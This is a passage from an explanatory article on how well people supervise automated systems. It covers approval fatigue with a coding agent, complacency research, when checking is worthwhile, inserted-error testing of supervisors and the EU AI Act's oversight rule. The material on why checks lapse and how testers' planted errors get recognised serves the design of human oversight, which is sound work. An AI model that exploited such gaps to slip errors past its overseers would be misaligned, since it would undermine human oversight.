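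**Relaxed checking.** Automatic approval may also have increased because people are tired of being asked. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they had not simply started agreeing to everything.

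An approval rate of 97 per cent would be appropriate if at least 97 per cent of requests were harmless. To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

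This is stronger evidence of poor checking than any approval rate, because the researchers knew which command was wrong. It is less clear how far it applies to ordinary users, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

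Professional expertise does not seem to prevent deference. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI agent that the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time. Because the assignment was random, the agent's skill at picking the best option can't explain the agreement. But the decisions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake.

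**Who stays a user.** The rise in automatic approval from 20 to over 40 per cent could also occur without anyone changing their habits, if people who approve automatically are more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 16 of the first group and 24 of the second still use the agent months later, 40 per cent of the remaining users approve automatically, as do 40 per cent of sessions if everyone is equally active. People who distrust the agent or dislike answering its requests have good reason to leave.

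Anthropic's data give some reason to suspect such a pattern. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 per cent of the time and everyone else 5 to 7 per cent. People who often abandon sessions seem more likely to give up the product, although the two are not the same.

The experienced users also used the agent unusually often. The February analysis included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day, weekends included. They may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would show how many changed their approval habits.

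A product's default settings may change how people supervise it. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had chosen another setting could keep it, but a new user who lets the agent run without approving each step may never have decided to trust it.

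## What partly trusting supervisors check and miss

A packing supervisor who accepts a robot's suggested grasps without checking them may be careless, or may have judged correctly that checking isn't worth the time. The same is true of a user who approves a coding agent's requests without reading them. To tell which is true of the supervisor, we need to know how often the robot is wrong, how much harm a missed error does and how long a check takes.

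### When a check is worth the time

Let *p* be the error rate that a supervisor believes the robot has, *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from missing an error instead of correcting it, and *c* the cost of a check. If she never stops a good suggestion, she should check when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and finds 80 per cent of errors, and each missed error takes 200 seconds to clear up and repack. Checking saves time on average when p, the probability that a suggestion is wrong, is above 10 / (0.8 × 200), or 6.25 per cent. The table gives the average time lost per suggestion, including time spent on checks.

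| Robot's true error rate | If she checks | If she doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11.2 s | 6 s |
| 5% | 12 s | 10 s |
| 6.25% | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |
| 15% | 16 s | 30 s |

A supervisor who believes the error rate is 5 per cent will stop checking. If the true rate is 15 per cent, each unchecked suggestion loses 14 seconds on average, or about an hour and a half over a day of 400 grasps. If she instead believes the rate is 15 per cent when it is 5, each check wastes only 2 seconds on average.

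The supervisor is therefore right to check less if the robot has improved enough. Once retraining has cut the error rate to 3 per cent, she should stop checking, even though she will then miss every remaining error. But if the robot is packing glass and a missed error wastes 2,000 seconds, the threshold for checking falls to 0.625 per cent, so she should keep checking the same robot.

Partial trust can work better than checking everything. If the packing arm handles equal numbers of boxes and bags, and gets 2 per cent of the boxes and 30 per cent of the bags wrong, checking only the bags saves an average of 19 seconds per suggestion compared with no checks. Checking everything saves 15.6 seconds. Checking a random half saves 7.8 seconds, so two supervisors who each check half of the suggestions can get very different results.

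Trusting selectively may be harder when reliable and unreliable advice are mixed together. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses with suggestions from automated aids. When a good aid (82 per cent right) and a useless one (50 per cent) appeared in separate sessions, students could learn how far to rely on each. When the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random, reliability affected the students' performance less. Boxes and bags also reach the packing arm in mixed order, but the supervisor can see which is which.

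### The dispute over complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, quotes them in its article *Complacency* when it questions whether the word helps accident investigators.

The checking threshold supports their objection. A supervisor who carefully checks every suggestion from a robot with a 15 per cent error rate will still miss a fifth of its errors, or three per 100 suggestions. A supervisor who rightly leaves a robot with a 3 per cent error rate unchecked will miss the same number. Design also affects checking. If a clumsy screen makes each check take 30 seconds instead of 10, the threshold rises to 18.75 per cent, and a sensible supervisor will stop checking the robot with the 15 per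 cent error rate.

Researchers who study complacency have responded by assessing how people monitor automation as well as what they miss. Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed automation failures had looked at the automated task less than other operators. Placing that task in the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so where people look probably does not fully explain the misses.

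Judging whether supervisors are complacent requires a standard for how much monitoring is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes one for a flight simulation by assigning penalties to the ways people divide their attention. In data from an earlier experiment, monitoring incurred higher penalties among people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable, which gives some support to the claim that they were complacent.

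In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. With the checking threshold, that is true only when all the error rates being considered are on the same side of it. At the packing station, for example, a supervisor should check every suggestion whether the robot is wrong 10 per cent of the time or 40 per cent. A learning robot's error rate may cross the threshold as it improves, so a standard that was right in the first month can be wrong by the third.

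Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper is discussed by Aerossurance, proposed dropping the label and asking how people perceive and tolerate risk. A supervisor may stop checking because she underestimates the robot's error rate, or because she knows the rate and thinks a broken bottle hardly matters. Showing her the true rate would help only if she had underestimated it.

Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back safely from their work site while trains were running, and they assumed they could do the same after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency was a factor, but it is more informative to say that one safe walk had taught them very little about how dangerous the next would be.

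### Missing failures while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

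After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation had varying reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability.

People were clearly able to see the failures, so the misses came from how they divided their attention. That doesn't prove they divided it badly. When someone is also steering, each look at the gauges takes time away from the controls, which raises *c*. For someone with nothing else to do, *c* is close to zero and looking is nearly always worthwhile.

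The difference between constant and varying reliability is stronger evidence of complacency, because both groups had the same other tasks. People whose automation kept changing had a reason to keep checking it, since a routine that worked well ten minutes earlier might now work poorly. A robot that engineers retrain at weekends may behave much the same from Monday to Friday, so its supervisor gets no reminder during the week that its reliability can change.

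In a 2010 review of the later research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency is a shift of attention towards manual tasks, and sometimes a reasonable one. Both experts and novices show complacency, so experience alone does not seem to prevent it.

A lack of competing tasks may also explain why Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with people missing fewer errors by a competent robot arm than by an incompetent one. Their participants stood beside the arm and had little to do except watch and correct it. A packing supervisor who also has labels to print is more like the people in the flight simulator.

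Muir and Moray (1996) reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* that operators of a simulated pasteurising plant monitored its automation less when they trusted it more. Lee and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 and got results inconsistent with the original. Their results cast doubt on how dependably trust predicts monitoring, but they do not test the effect of constant reliability that Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993.

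*Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* (Hopko, Wang and Mehta, 2022) reviews 61 studies of people working beside robots. They report that people supervise a robot less as they trust it more, and that supervisors perform worse as the robot becomes more reliable. But few of the studies examined how trust or workload affected performance. Excluding four unusually large studies, the average sample was about 21 people.

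Even a supervisor who follows changes in reliability well may not catch more errors. Zhang and colleagues cite Merritt and others, who found no evidence that people who adjusted their trust to an aid's changing reliability were better at identifying its failures. One possible reason is that both the old and new estimates of the error rate can be above the checking threshold. A supervisor who correctly lowers her estimate from 30 to 15 per cent should still check every suggestion, just as she did before.

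Some experiments may also exclude the people who rely most on automation. Zhang and colleagues removed four of their 36 students because those four were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the reliable aid misled them. The researchers took the low scores as a sign that the students were not engaged in the task, but a student who trusted the aid too much could have scored as low.

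### Why rare errors are harder to spot

As a robot improves, fewer checks are worthwhile, and the low-prevalence effect makes supervisors more likely to miss an error when they do check. If *d* fell from 93 to 84 and then 70 per cent, as the detection rate did in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the threshold for checking would rise from 5.4 to 6.0 and then 7.1 per cent.

People require stronger evidence before they report a rare target, and they may also stop looking for it sooner. When nearly every grasp is good, a quick glance is nearly always enough, which encourages a quicker one next time. If the arm's error rate falls from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, a supervisor who sees 400 grasps a day will encounter only four errors instead of 60, which gives her little practice at recognising them. Vigilance also declines during monitoring work, and trying harder often doesn't prevent this.

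The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Retraining can remove the obvious bad grasps, for which the engineers have many corrections, but leave unusual ones that nobody has learned to recognise.

Even so, supervisors usually miss fewer errors in total when the robot is better. If the robot's error rate fell from 10 to 1 per cent and the share of errors that supervisors missed rose from 16 to 30 per cent, missed errors would still fall from 16 to 3 per 1,000 suggestions.

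Checking every suggestion would not reveal an error of omission, where the software makes no suggestion when it should. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) distinguish automation bias, which is following wrong advice, from failing to cope when advice is missing, which they associate with complacency. A gripper position drawn on the wrong part of a bottle is wrong advice. If the software does not detect the bottle, there is no suggestion to check, and a supervisor who looks only at suggestions will leave the bottle in the bin.

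### Losing the evidence that would correct a mistake

Once the supervisor who wrongly believes the robot's error rate is 5 per cent stops checking, she sees far fewer of the outcomes that could correct her. Her estimate can therefore stay at 5 per cent indefinitely while the robot is wrong 15 per cent of the time.

A supervisor who overestimates the error rate keeps checking, finds fewer errors than she expected, and gradually lowers her estimate. Excessive trust can therefore last longer than excessive distrust. Suppose a company hires supervisors whose first estimates are too high as often as they are too low. After some months, many of the high estimates will have fallen, but the low ones will remain among those who stopped checking. The group will then trust the robot too much on average.

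She notices dropped bottles even without checking, so they would break this pattern, but she would miss crushed corners unless she checked. After the update that raised the error rate for boxes to 8 per cent, boxes would be worth checking, but little would prompt a supervisor who had stopped looking at them to start again. Drivers who look away from the road have the same problem, because usually nothing happens to show them that they should have been watching.

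Supervisors who checked a few suggestions at random would keep getting some evidence of the robot's reliability, but they would still take a long time to notice small changes. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* examines how far an aid's reliability has to fall, unannounced, before people conclude that the aid has failed. In the study, 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that began at 75 or 90 per cent reliability. Its reliability then fell by 5 or 10 per cent or stayed the same.

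Suppose the packing arm's reliability falls from 90 to 85 per cent, and its supervisor makes 20 random checks a day, each with an 80 per cent chance of catching an error if there is one. Even if she interpreted the results perfectly, she would need about 310 checks, or 16 working days, before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to one. A fall to 80 per cent would take about 87 checks, or just over four days. The engineers retrain the model every weekend, so they would have replaced it before she could detect the smaller fall.

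### Changing the assistance when trust is high or low

Designers could instead make the machine respond to the supervisor's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with doctors diagnosing synthetic patients and graduates answering school science questions. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. They learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

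Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent when it was higher. For a person supervising a robot, the corresponding mistakes are missing its errors and intervening needlessly.

These figures cover only cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, so rejecting the AI's suggestion was more reasonable than it may appear. Without help, the doctors were right 74 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 71 per cent. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, the AI would be right in only about 41 per cent of disagreements and the doctor in about 48 per cent. The researchers also did not assign trust at random, so doctors who trusted the AI more may have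 differed in other ways, such as being less sure of their own diagnoses.

Srinivasan and Thomason then randomly assigned people to different kinds of assistance:

- **Supporting explanations when trust was below 5.** The AI gave reasons for its answer. Rejection of correct answers fell by 13 to 31 per cent across the three versions of the experiment, and final accuracy at low trust improved by 10 to 19 per cent.
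- **Counter-explanations when trust was above 8.** The AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 10 to 23 per cent, and final accuracy at high trust improved by 8 to 20 per cent.
- **A forced pause when trust was above 8.** People had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. This also reduced acceptance of wrong answers and improved accuracy.
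- **A message that the AI was thinking, when trust was below 5.** It appeared for 10 seconds before the advice and did not help.

Explanations generally worked better when they appeared only at these moments. Showing supporting explanations on every case lowered the doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations come across many misleading ones and stop believing them.

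Some of the gain may have come from extra time to think rather than from the explanations, because people who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The results for the message about thinking don't rule this out, because that message delayed the advice without giving people more time to consider it.

The method also worked when a real language model answered the science questions. The table compares 30 people who received ordinary assistance with 30 who received supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high.

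| | Ordinary assistance | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

All these figures cover only disagreements. They also compare moments selected by people's level of trust, and the assistance could have changed that trust and therefore which moments were included. The gains are probably real, since they appeared in several versions of the experiment, but their size is less certain.

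The method would be harder to use in a warehouse. Participants reported their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not replace those reports with estimates based on how the interaction had gone. Their best estimate correlated with the ratings at only 0.51 and was poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. Unlike packing supervisors, participants also learned the right answer every time.

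High trust is sometimes justified, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge. If the packing arm has improved to a 3 per cent error rate and its supervisor trusts it accordingly, a forced 10-second check on every grasp would waste about 5 seconds per suggestion. A system that adapts to trust alone would impose this delay just when her trust had become justified. It would need to compare her trust with the robot's measured reliability to avoid this.

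### Robots that learn when to ask for help

A robot can also direct the supervisor's attention by asking for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software to decide when an exploring robot should ask, using data from the earlier experiment with novices and experts in simulated tunnels. Human help sometimes made things worse in that experiment, so the software had to learn when help was likely to be useful as well as when the robot was in trouble.

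In training, an alert earned 6 to 11 points if a person then intervened and the robot explored new ground, with more points for more ground. It lost a point if the intervention achieved nothing. An alert that nobody answered lost a point if the robot recovered by itself, but earned one if the robot stayed stuck.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions while also checking labels on objects the robot had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds. In the remaining session, the trained software triggered the alerts. The order of the sessions was random.

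| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 19 per cent more ground than with no alerts, and supervisors reported the lowest workload. Trust was highest with the fixed-rule alerts, but the differences in trust were not statistically significant. A study of 20 people could have missed a modest difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people found the fixed-rule alerts easier to understand because these came when the robot had visibly stopped or slowed.

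Workload fell by 12 points between the sessions without alerts and those with learned alerts, although the robot used the same navigation software in both. The timing of the robot's requests had improved, but a company that compared only the workload scores could have concluded that its navigation had improved.

Participants said that alerts spared them from watching the robot continuously and were most useful while they were busy with the labels. This is sensible as long as the software detects trouble. But a supervisor who looks up only when alerted sees mainly the failures the software can predict, and may come to think there are no others. The ten-minute sessions were too short to show whether people stop looking between alerts after weeks of use.

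## Study designs that separate familiarity from improvement

A typical deployment record covers new supervisors working with the first model and, weeks later, experienced supervisors working with the latest one. It doesn't show how an experienced supervisor would handle the old model, or how a newcomer would handle the new one. A company that also tests those two pairings can estimate how much of a fall in interventions came from improvements in the robot.

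### The two-by-two comparison

All four results can be calculated from the invented figures used earlier for the packing station. The old model gets 20 per cent of grasps wrong and the new one 8 per cent. Supervisors stop 90 per cent of the errors with or without practice, but practice cuts the share of good suggestions they stop needlessly from 10 to 2 per cent.

| Interventions per 100 suggestions | Old model | New model |
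|---|---|---|
| New supervisor | 26.0 | 16.4 |
| Experienced supervisor | 19.6 | 9.0 |

Changing the model lowers the rate by 9.6 points among new supervisors (from 26.0 to 16.4) and by 10.6 points among experienced ones (from 19.6 to 9.0). The total fall, from 26.0 to 9.0, is 17.0 points, which leaves 7.4 points for familiarity if the model's effect is measured among new supervisors, or 6.4 if it is measured among experienced ones. Researchers using a simple before-and-after design would see only the total fall and attribute all of it to the new model.

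The answers differ because the new model makes 92 good suggestions per 100 instead of 80, so a newcomer has more good suggestions to stop needlessly. Neither answer is more correct. A warehouse with mostly experienced staff should expect the larger benefit from the new model.

The table can't show whether the effect of familiarity is harmless. Suppose an experienced supervisor stops 75 per cent of the old model's errors and 5.75 per cent of its good suggestions. With the new model she relaxes further, and stops 60 per cent of the errors and 4.6 per cent of the good suggestions. Her intervention rates are again 19.6 and 9.0, but with the new model she misses 3.2 errors per 100 suggestions instead of 0.8. To rule this out, the company also has to measure how many errors she catches.

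### Testing the robot without help

Unaided tests on new tasks measure the robot's error rate without influence from the supervisor. Ankile and colleagues ran blinded tests of this kind. They kept the model fixed within each round, so every result in a round came from the same version. They also drew new starting positions for each round's 50 tests, because reusing positions where the robot had since practised would have inflated its results.

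The main drawback is the time needed. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20 to 8 per cent, engineers need about 130 unaided grasp attempts with each version. To detect a further fall from 8 to 5 per cent, they need about 1,050 with each. At 400 attempts a day, testing both versions takes more than five days, and the engineers will replace the model at the weekend, so they may have to compare versions a month apart.

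Tests in which the robot works without help overstate its ability if the test objects are easier than the real orders. They also don't measure whether the supervisor is catching fewer errors than before.

### Keeping or bringing back the old model

A company can measure the effect of familiarity by randomly choosing some stations to keep the old model while the others receive updates. If interventions fall from 26.0 to 19.6 at the stations with the old model, the cause must be a change in the supervisors or in something that affects every station, such as the mix of orders, because the model stayed the same. If interventions fall by 17.0 points at the updated stations over the same weeks, the extra 10.6 points are the effect of the updates.

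That effect includes any change the better model causes in the supervisors. Ankile and colleagues note that an operator becomes more passive as a robot makes fewer mistakes. Supervisors at the frozen stations still see the robot fail at about one grasp in five, so they may stay more alert than those at the other stations.

Freezing a model also prevents it from improving. Over ten weeks, a frozen station could produce up to 2,400 more wrong suggestions than an updated one, and a supervisor who stops 90 per cent of errors would miss up to 240 of them. A shorter trial would produce fewer extra errors but might end before anyone became complacent.

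Alternatively, the company can bring back the old model for occasional sessions without telling supervisors which ones. If an experienced supervisor intervenes 19.6 times per 100 suggestions with the old model and 9.0 with the new one in the same week, her experience can't explain the difference. Liang and colleagues used this kind of blind, random assignment in the study where they checked for drift among their users.

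The result is harder to interpret if the new model has made her less watchful. Suppose that when the old model returns, she still stops only 60 per cent of errors and 4.6 per cent of good suggestions. She will intervene 15.7 times per 100 suggestions, so the new model will seem to have saved only 6.7 interventions instead of 10.6. She will also miss 8 errors per 100 suggestions, up from 2. This is useful to know because she would be likely to miss errors in the same way after a bad update, but a second person should check her work while the old model is running.

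The supervisor may also have learned where the new model tends to fail, so she may look in the wrong places when the old one returns. She has time to adjust during a long session, but the results of a very short one mostly reflect her surprise. It is fairer to tell all supervisors beforehand that versions will vary, but not when.

### New supervisors and staggered updates

If running the old model would be unsafe, a company can give the new model to newly trained supervisors and compare them with experienced ones. In the example, the new supervisors intervene 16.4 times per 100 suggestions and the experienced ones 9.0 times, so familiarity accounts for 7.4 interventions per 100. The company may be able to recruit the new supervisors through its ordinary hiring, at little extra cost.

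Differences between people make this comparison imprecise. In the *I3L* study, one operator began with more than twice the share of control of the other two. If supervisors' intervention rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, a comparison of ten newcomers with ten experienced people has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, which is as large as the effect. With 40 people in each group, the margin falls to about 3.6 points.

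The experienced group also includes only supervisors who stayed in the job, and they may have been calmer or more trusting from the start. Newcomers gain experience quickly, so researchers should analyse their first few hours separately.

A company with several sites can update them at different times, in random order, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. Suppose familiarity lowers the intervention rate by 0.7 points a week at two sites, and only one of them receives an update in week 5. If the updated site's rate falls by 10.7 points that week and the other's falls by 0.7, the update accounts for 10 points. The company can check whether the result holds when the second site receives the update in week 8.

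The Volvo trial by Reagan and colleagues shows why researchers need to schedule software updates deliberately. Its unrequested updates fell between groups of drivers who also differed in training and in how much they drove, which makes the effect of the updates hard to separate from those differences.

Staggering updates across sites delays the benefit at some of them and means engineers must support two versions at once. It can also lead researchers to attribute some of the effect of the robot's improvement to familiarity, because supervisors' estimates of reliability lag behind a sudden change and their interventions may keep falling for weeks. Announcing an update can itself change how supervisors behave, so every site should hear the same news at the same time. The number of sites matters more than the number of supervisors, because people who work together pick up each other's habits.

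### Inserting known errors

None of these comparisons directly measures how many errors a supervisor catches. A company can measure this by inserting suggestions it knows to be wrong and counting how many she stops.

Asking supervisors how well they are doing is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways easy to overlook. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some had run only generic checks, and others had found evidence of the defect but misread it.

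Experts also miss planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts caught 44 per cent of the errors researchers had planted in the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos, and objected to 10 per cent of the system's correct judgements. They caught 51 per cent of the false positives and 40 per cent of the false negatives, so a test with only one kind of error could overstate or understate how many errors experts catch.

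Airports have used inserted errors for years. In *threat image projection*, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A security screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

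Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software had inserted a threat into 2.9 per cent of bags. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this as *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of luck. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as long has reliability

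k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r].

This formula fitted the airport's data well. On average, 125 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. It took 214 tests to reach 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend for decisions about individuals. If a packing company inserted errors into 3 per cent of suggestions, a supervisor who sees 400 suggestions a day would complete 125 tests in about ten working days and 214 in about 18. The company might need more tests if its supervisors' scores are close together. At the airport, the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled in four years as screeners' scores converged near the maximum.

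Buser and colleagues also compared screeners' scores on inserted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 per cent of these items, and their odds of finding one rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in score. But they detected inserted threats more often than real ones, so a score of 90 per cent does not mean that a screener will find 90 per cent of real weapons.

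The average score rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images each year. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. A company that keeps inserting the same few bad grasps would have the same problem.

Airports also insert threat images to counter the low-prevalence effect. The airport data can't show whether this works, because they include no comparison group without inserted images. If the robot at the packing station made errors in 1 per cent of its suggestions, inserting 3 errors per 100 suggestions would make errors about four times as common. If this kept the supervisor more alert, the measured catch rate would apply only while the insertions continued.

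The company also needs to know how often she stops good suggestions, because someone who stops everything will catch every inserted error. Buser and colleagues lacked this figure because the airport's system recorded only the total number of bags rejected without an inserted threat, and many of those bags contained liquids or electronics that broke the rules. A packing company could get the figure by having a second person review each stopped grasp.

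### Objections to inserted errors

A deliberate mistake by a robot arm could break goods or injure someone. But when the supervisor approves each grasp beforehand, a wrong suggestion only appears as a mark on her screen. If she accepts it, the software can cancel the grasp before the arm moves and tell her it was a test.

If an arm acts without waiting for approval, its supervisors have to be tested another way. The company could replay recordings of past errors to supervisors who work remotely. Airports can similarly show screeners prepared images of whole bags, but only where the screeners can't see that the real bag is different. A supervisor standing beside the arm would notice the mismatch. She could be tested in a simulator instead, but she would know she was being tested, so the result would measure how well she can recognise errors, not how often she looks for them during a normal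 shift.

**Learning to spot the test.** Some airport screeners have reported noticing the threats inserted into X-ray images as tests because they looked artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners 600 of an airport's test images, with and without the inserted threat. In almost one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without these flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 per cent of inserted threats instead of 11.7 per cent.

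A larger problem was that many test images were too easy. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, detection fell by about 10 percentage points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, so realistic difficulty may matter more than hiding every sign of a test. For the packing arm, the best errors to insert are probably the robot's own recent mistakes, including those that supervisors missed, with new ones added after each update.

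Tests can also falsely reassure people. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as inserted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no threat was inserted. They recommend continuing covert tests for this reason, and because inserted images can't be used to assess physical searches. A packing company could occasionally put a badly packed box on the line to see whether anyone finds it.

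Inserting errors to test a supervisor can unfairly lower her trust in the robot. If the robot is right 99 per cent of the time and the company inserts 3 errors per 100 suggestions, she will see about 96 per cent correct. She may then keep checking suggestions when it is no longer worthwhile. Telling her after each test that the company inserted the error should help her discount it, but the airport studies don't show how well this works because they measured detection, not trust. Analysts must also exclude the inserted errors from the intervention rate, which could otherwise rise by up to 3 percentage points.

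### Measuring spare attention with a second task

In a common second-task test, a small device buzzes every three to five seconds and the supervisor presses a button as soon as she feels the buzz. Slower responses and missed buzzes suggest that the main task is taking more of her attention. The equipment is cheap, and a foot pedal can replace the button if she needs both hands.

A supervisor may respond faster to a buzzer after ten weeks because supervising the robot has become easier or because she is checking it less. Researchers can help distinguish the two by inserting errors into the robot's suggestions. If she still stops 90 per cent of them, supervising has probably become easier, but if she now stops only 60 per cent, she is probably checking less. She may also have become better at responding to the buzzer, so researchers should test her on it alone in every session and compare the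 results. Short test periods are best, because a second task can draw attention away from the robot.

### What to measure before reducing supervision

Before an operator of robots cuts supervision, it should have at least the following:

- the current model's error rate for each type of object, from tests without human help on new tasks
- the share of inserted errors that supervisors stop, and the share of good suggestions that they stop needlessly
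- the error rate among accepted suggestions, from a second person's check of a random sample
- a record of the tasks the robot received and of those that supervisors sent elsewhere
- an estimate of the harm that a missed error does

A company that has these measurements can decide about supervision without knowing exactly how much of the earlier fall in interventions came from changes in the robot and how much from changes in its supervisors. Knowing this would still help the company judge whether retraining is worth its cost and predict what will happen when experienced staff leave.

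The sample of accepted suggestions need not be large. If a second person checks 300 and finds no errors, the true error rate among all accepted suggestions is probably below 1 per cent. This check can also find kinds of error that nobody thought to insert.

The decision should allow for uncertainty in the measurements. If supervisors check a share *s* of suggestions and stop a share *h* of the errors they check, then

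missed errors = e × (1 − s × h).

Suppose a warehouse can tolerate missed errors in 5 per cent of suggestions, and its robot fails in 8 of 100 unaided tests. The true error rate could plausibly be from 4 to 15 per cent. If supervisors check half of the suggestions and stop 90 per cent of the errors they check, they could miss errors in 2.3 to 8.3 per cent of suggestions. After 80 failures in 1,000 tests, that range narrows to 3.6 to 5.4 per cent, but its upper end is still above the limit. Checking 60 per cent of suggestions would lower the upper end to 4.5 per cent. The company should keep inserting errors after the change, because supervisors may become less careful.

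European law will require less than this. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must enable their overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline shows that this will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add the relevant requirements to the EU's machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act's focus on the providers of AI systems is inadequate for dealing with automation bias caused by design and working conditions.
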